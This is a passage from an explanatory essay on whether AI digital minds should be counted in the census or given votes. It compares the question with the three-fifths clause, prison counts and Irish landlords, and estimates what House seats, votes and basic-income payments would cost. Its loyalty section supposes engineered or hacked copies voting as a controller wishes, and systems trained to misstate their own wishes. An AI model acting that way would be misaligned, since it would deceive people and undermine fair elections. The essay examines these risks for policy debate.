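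Nobody controls the copies in Calo's story. The machine makes them for its own reasons, unlike a slaveholder or a landlord who gains from people under his control. The copies ask to be counted before they ask to vote. If they were counted but could not vote, the votes of the humans around them would carry more weight, as the votes of people who live near a prison do. Letting the copies vote would give the power to them or to anyone who could tell them how to vote.

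### Voting-clones

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the same problem from the perspective of the person who pays for the copies. They asked what people would do if humans could reproduce as easily as software. They thought that if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon restrict births, because some people would have enormous numbers of children they could not support.

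They applied the same reasoning to elections. If humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who was "willing and able to afford to create the largest number of voting-clones." One possible change would make the creator share his vote with the copies.

Sharing one vote among a voter and their copies removes the reward for adding copies, whereas the three-fifths clause only reduced the reward for each added enslaved person. If one voter made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 would have a thousandth of a vote, and together they would still have one. Under the three-fifths clause, 999 more enslaved people added 599.4 to a state's count. A shared vote also leaves each copy with almost no say because of a decision its creator made. And a company has no vote to share, so the proposal doesn't settle what minds made by a company would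 receive.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) wrote that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one-person ..." They also suggested that a government might limit the political power of illegally made copies, partly to reduce the incentive to make them.

AI Frontiers warns that a single company, the likely controller, could create very large numbers of digital persons with the right to vote. This might concentrate power in the company or in the AI systems acting together. The article still opposes a general ban on AI personhood, because some kinds of legal status might help courts hold AI systems responsible for harm. It suggests that banning only AI voting would address the problem better.

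### Whether copies are separate persons

A census taker would have to know where one digital mind ended and the next began. In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar doubt that there would be a clear answer. They begin with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life is a full and equal member of society. They argue that an AI system could have both abilities without being conscious, although they do not think any current system does.

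Such a system could split into identical copies, merge them again, or go back to an earlier version of itself. The principle of one person, one vote assumes that persons are separate and easy to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore ask how many votes the system should have in a fair election, and they leave the question open. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar doubt in a footnote, saying that an exact copy might be a new person or the original running in a second place.

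If a thousand identical copies counted as one person, copying would add nothing to the count and the incentive would disappear. But a controller could get around this rule by making each copy slightly different. The government would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately, and controllers would have a reason to make them just different enough.

Counting would also depend on honest reports. Virginia planters claimed land for immigrants who never existed, even though a clerk could in principle have asked to see them. A data center's operator might be the only one who knew how many minds were running, and might also gain from a high count. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine private computers, report whether it had found a crime, and erase everything else it had seen. Such an inspector could perhaps count minds too, but someone would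 first have to define what to count.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to strict checks on moral grounds. They think it would be insulting to test a being that seems as capable of moral reasoning and independent choice as a human, so it should get the benefit of the doubt. Their approach would protect real persons from exclusion, but it would also make it easier for a controller to fill a count with systems that seemed this capable for the length of an interview.

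### How fast the numbers could grow

Before the Civil War, the enslaved population grew at a rate that doubled it every 29 years. Digital minds could double as fast as someone could find computers to run them on. Starting from one mind, a population that doubled daily would reach 1,048,576 in 20 days, which is more than the population of an average House district.

Shulman and Bostrom think the number of digital minds could grow exponentially, or even faster, until something limited it. They do not estimate how large it would become. The supply of hardware is an obvious limit, but a controller who wanted minds only for the count would not need to build any hardware. A firm with a large data center could stop its ordinary work for a day and run as many countable minds as its machines could hold.

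A firm could wait until the week before the census to decide how many digital minds to run, whereas a planter who wanted a larger count in 1810 had to buy people well in advance, and a state that wanted more prisoners had to convict them.

### What a House seat would cost

An average House district held about 761,000 people in 2020. If running one counted mind through census day cost $10, adding an average seat to a state would cost about $7.6 million. Enough enslaved people for one seat would have cost $16.5 million in 1803, when a dollar was worth much more.

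The $10 is an assumption, since nobody knows how much computing a countable mind would need. The result also depends heavily on how long the mind would have to run. The table varies both and assumes that each additional day costs as much as the first.

| Cost of running one mind for a day | Seat if minds run for one day | Seat if they run for 183 days | Seat if they run for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
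| $0.10 | $76,100 | $13.9 million | $278 million |
| $1 | $761,000 | $139 million | $2.8 billion |
| $10 | $7.6 million | $1.4 billion | $27.8 billion |
| $100 | $76.1 million | $13.9 billion | $278 billion |

The length of time matters so much because the census now counts the population as of a single day, April 1. A baby born that day counts toward the state's total for ten years, even if the family moves away the next morning. Under the same rule, a controller could start 761,000 minds on April 1 and delete them on April 2. Enslaved people and prisoners could not disappear between censuses in this way, so someone had to feed and house them all year.

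Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a reason for not counting minds that last only a day. They say Rawls's two abilities belong to a person over a complete life. A copy of a language model that runs for several minutes might be able to feel something, but they think it is much less clear that such a copy could be a person. A government that agreed might require minds to have existed for some time before counting them. At $10 a day for each mind, a requirement of just over half a year would raise the price of a seat from $7.6 million to $1.4 billion.

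These are average costs, and a state close to gaining or losing a seat could pay far less. New York lost a House seat after the 2020 census that it would have kept with 89 more residents, if no other state's count had changed. At $10 each, 89 digital minds would have cost $890. But New York could not have known in advance how many it would need, so to be safe it would have had to add many more.

If digital minds made up half of everyone counted, they would account for about half of the seats in the House, which would go to the states that held them. This would take about 331 million digital minds, as many as there were people in 2020, and would cost $3.3 billion at $10 each for one day. The House is fixed at 435 seats, so every seat gained this way would come from another state. The other states would then have a strong reason to add digital minds of their own, much as Irish landlords felt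 they had to create voters because their rivals did. If every state added them in proportion to its population, none would gain a seat despite the expense.

### Who would receive the credit

If the minds could not vote, the state's human voters would choose who filled a seat that a firm had spent $7.6 million to add, and the firm would have to lobby the new member like any other. It might do better to spend the money on lobbying. The planter who bought 50 people had the same problem, although he added only about a thousandth of a seat, while one large data center might add a whole one.

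The people living near the data center could gain a great deal of voting power. If 700,000 of the 761,000 residents of a district were digital minds without votes, the other 61,000 would elect a House member, and each of their votes would have more than twelve times the usual weight. Some of them might work for the firm. A state government could also pay for the minds itself, or offer tax breaks to a firm that ran them. Legislators would be spending public money to increase their state's power, so they would avoid the collective action problem that planters faced.

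Votes would reward the controller more directly than seats would. A firm would need only 5,001 loyal digital voters to change the result of a House election that one side would otherwise have won by 5,000 votes. At $10 each, those voters would cost about $50,000. The firm would have to pay again at the next election, but it would not have to share the benefit with its neighbors. Most warnings about digital minds are about votes, and on these figures votes would be a much better bargain than seats.

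Payments could be an even stronger incentive to copy digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, meant to support people who have lost their jobs to AI. If digital minds received it too, they argue, rapid copying could soon exhaust the budget, and an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Suppose a government has $1 billion a month for a million people, or $1,000 each, and a digital mind costs $300 a month to run. A controller who could take the mind's income would make $700 a month on the first copy. Copying would stay profitable until the payment fell to $300, at which point there would be 3.3 million recipients, 2.3 million of them digital.

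Ordinary public funding could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. At $250 a year for each resident, the middle of the Minnesota estimate, a town that ran 10,000 counted minds for one day would spend $100,000 and receive $2.5 million a year until the next census. This is a far better return than any prison offered, although other towns would lose the money and would surely complain.

### Whether copies would stay loyal

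Controllers who gain only from the count don't need loyalty, because the people or minds they control can't vote against them. If digital minds could vote, they could vote against their maker, as Irish tenants voted against their landlords in the 1820s. The landlords could only threaten eviction, but the maker of a digital mind might be able to choose what the mind wanted.

Shulman and Bostrom fear that digital minds could outnumber people and, on ordinary democratic principles, take control of property and public money. One way to protect humans, they suggest, is to create a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to preserve a good outcome for both sides. They ask whether it would be wrong to shape a mind's preferences so precisely, and tentatively conclude that it might be acceptable, partly because a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences.

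Their purpose is benign, but the method is to add loyal members to a population to control a political result. A firm or a party could use the same method for its own ends. Bostrom and Shulman recognize this danger and think governments might force minds to be loyal to the existing authorities.

Engineered loyalty could also fail in every copy at once. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on one copy to find its psychological weaknesses, then use them against the rest. Attackers might also break into the computers and change what the minds wanted. The Catholic Association needed priests, local committees and an election campaign to win over the tenants of County Waterford, but a rival who found the right argument or software flaw might turn a million identical voters in an afternoon. The more of these voters a controller had made, the more it would lose.

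Perfect loyalty may also conflict with personhood. Rawls's second ability includes being able to change one's idea of a good life, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that an AI system would have to be able to do this in the right way to be a person. A mind that could never stop supporting its maker's cause might therefore not qualify for a vote, while one free enough to qualify might vote for somebody else. This would protect elections only if officials could tell the two kinds of mind apart, which is hard without the tests that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider insulting.

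### Profit as a reason to make more minds

Firms may create enormous numbers of digital minds even if no government counts them. Shulman and Bostrom think producers might keep adding minds as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Bostrom and Shulman warn that employers who want obedience could copy one unusually obedient mind into "an enormous exploited underclass". If those minds were counted, the credit their controllers gained would be a by-product of a profitable business, as it was for slaveholders when enslaved women had children.

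Counting could still increase the total population, and it might do so much more for digital minds than it did for enslaved people or prisoners. If firms keep making minds until the last one barely pays for itself, even a small reward would make the next one worthwhile. For example, no firm would run a mind for profit alone if it cost $10 a day to run and earned $9.90. But a town that received $250 a year for each counted resident could pay the firm 20 cents a day ($73 a year) to run the mind there, and both would gain.

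The number of prisoners could not have grown in this way, because holding an inmate cost far more than the population funding he brought in. But that funding might cover much or all of the cost of a cheap digital mind, and the number of minds could grow immediately in response.

The argument depends on costs falling as far as Shulman and Bostrom expect. They think a digital mind will probably need much less income than a human to live equally well, since it has no use for housing, food or transportation. If a mind that deserved to be counted needed a whole data center, nobody would create such a mind to gain $250 or a small fraction of a seat.

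### Reasons a government might never count them

Legal personhood would not automatically put digital minds in the census. Corporations are legal persons for many purposes, but no state gains House seats by registering more of them. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks that current social and legal trends point toward some form of political recognition for AI systems, and that corporate rights are one possible legal basis for it. A court that treated AI systems like corporations might let them own property or sign contracts without counting them as residents.

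Governments also know about the incentive in advance. The delegates in Philadelphia knew about it too, having heard the objection several times, and adopted the three-fifths count anyway. But the Southern delegates could refuse to join the union without it. No group with that much bargaining power is now asking for digital minds to be counted, and census officials who are trying to exclude many noncitizens seem unlikely to include software soon.

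AI companies might not want recognition for their systems either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. A firm that had to ask its digital workers for consent, and perhaps pay them, could lose far more than it gained from a few extra seats. Slaveholders did not face this trade-off, because the three-fifths count gave enslaved people no rights.

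Companies could avoid the issue by how they build their systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls's two abilities would probably appear only if developers deliberately designed for them. They cite a 2026 declaration, backed by a wide range of organizations, against designing AI systems that deserve personhood. A company might also train a system to say that it wanted no rights or vote, whether or not it had a claim to them. The system's failure to ask for them would then be poor evidence that it deserved neither.

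### What exclusion could do to the minds themselves

Leaving digital minds out of every count would remove the reward for making them, but it could also wrong them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that people do not get to choose whether to respect a person, so an AI system with the abilities that make humans persons has a claim to political standing, even if this makes politics much harder. They point to the long history of people denying that other groups of humans could really reason. They would consider it a grave moral failure to demand proof of consciousness from such a system when humans can't prove their own.

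Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Their answer depends on the reason for the different treatment, and they propose asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans with the same powers. A limit on copying passes this test if humans who could copy themselves would also need one. A shared vote also passes, at least for exact duplicates. A rule that denied a mind any political voice just because it ran on a computer would fail if the mind was otherwise the same as a human one.

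Excluding people from a count is different from excluding them from politics, as the history of the three-fifths clause shows. Leaving enslaved people out of the count would have reduced slaveholders' power without taking any from the enslaved, who had no say over the members elected in their name. It would not have given them any rights. Similarly, a government could refuse to give a data center's neighbors extra representation for the minds inside it without deciding that those minds had no interests. It would still have to find another way for them to be heard.

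Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons could have separate political systems, which would deal with each other somewhat as nations do. Humans would then not have to compete with millions of copies in the same elections. But whoever controlled the most copies could still dominate the artificial persons' own elections, so a separate system would need its own answer to Calo's question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not claim to know how such a system would work, and suggest that people first ask whether to create artificial persons at all.
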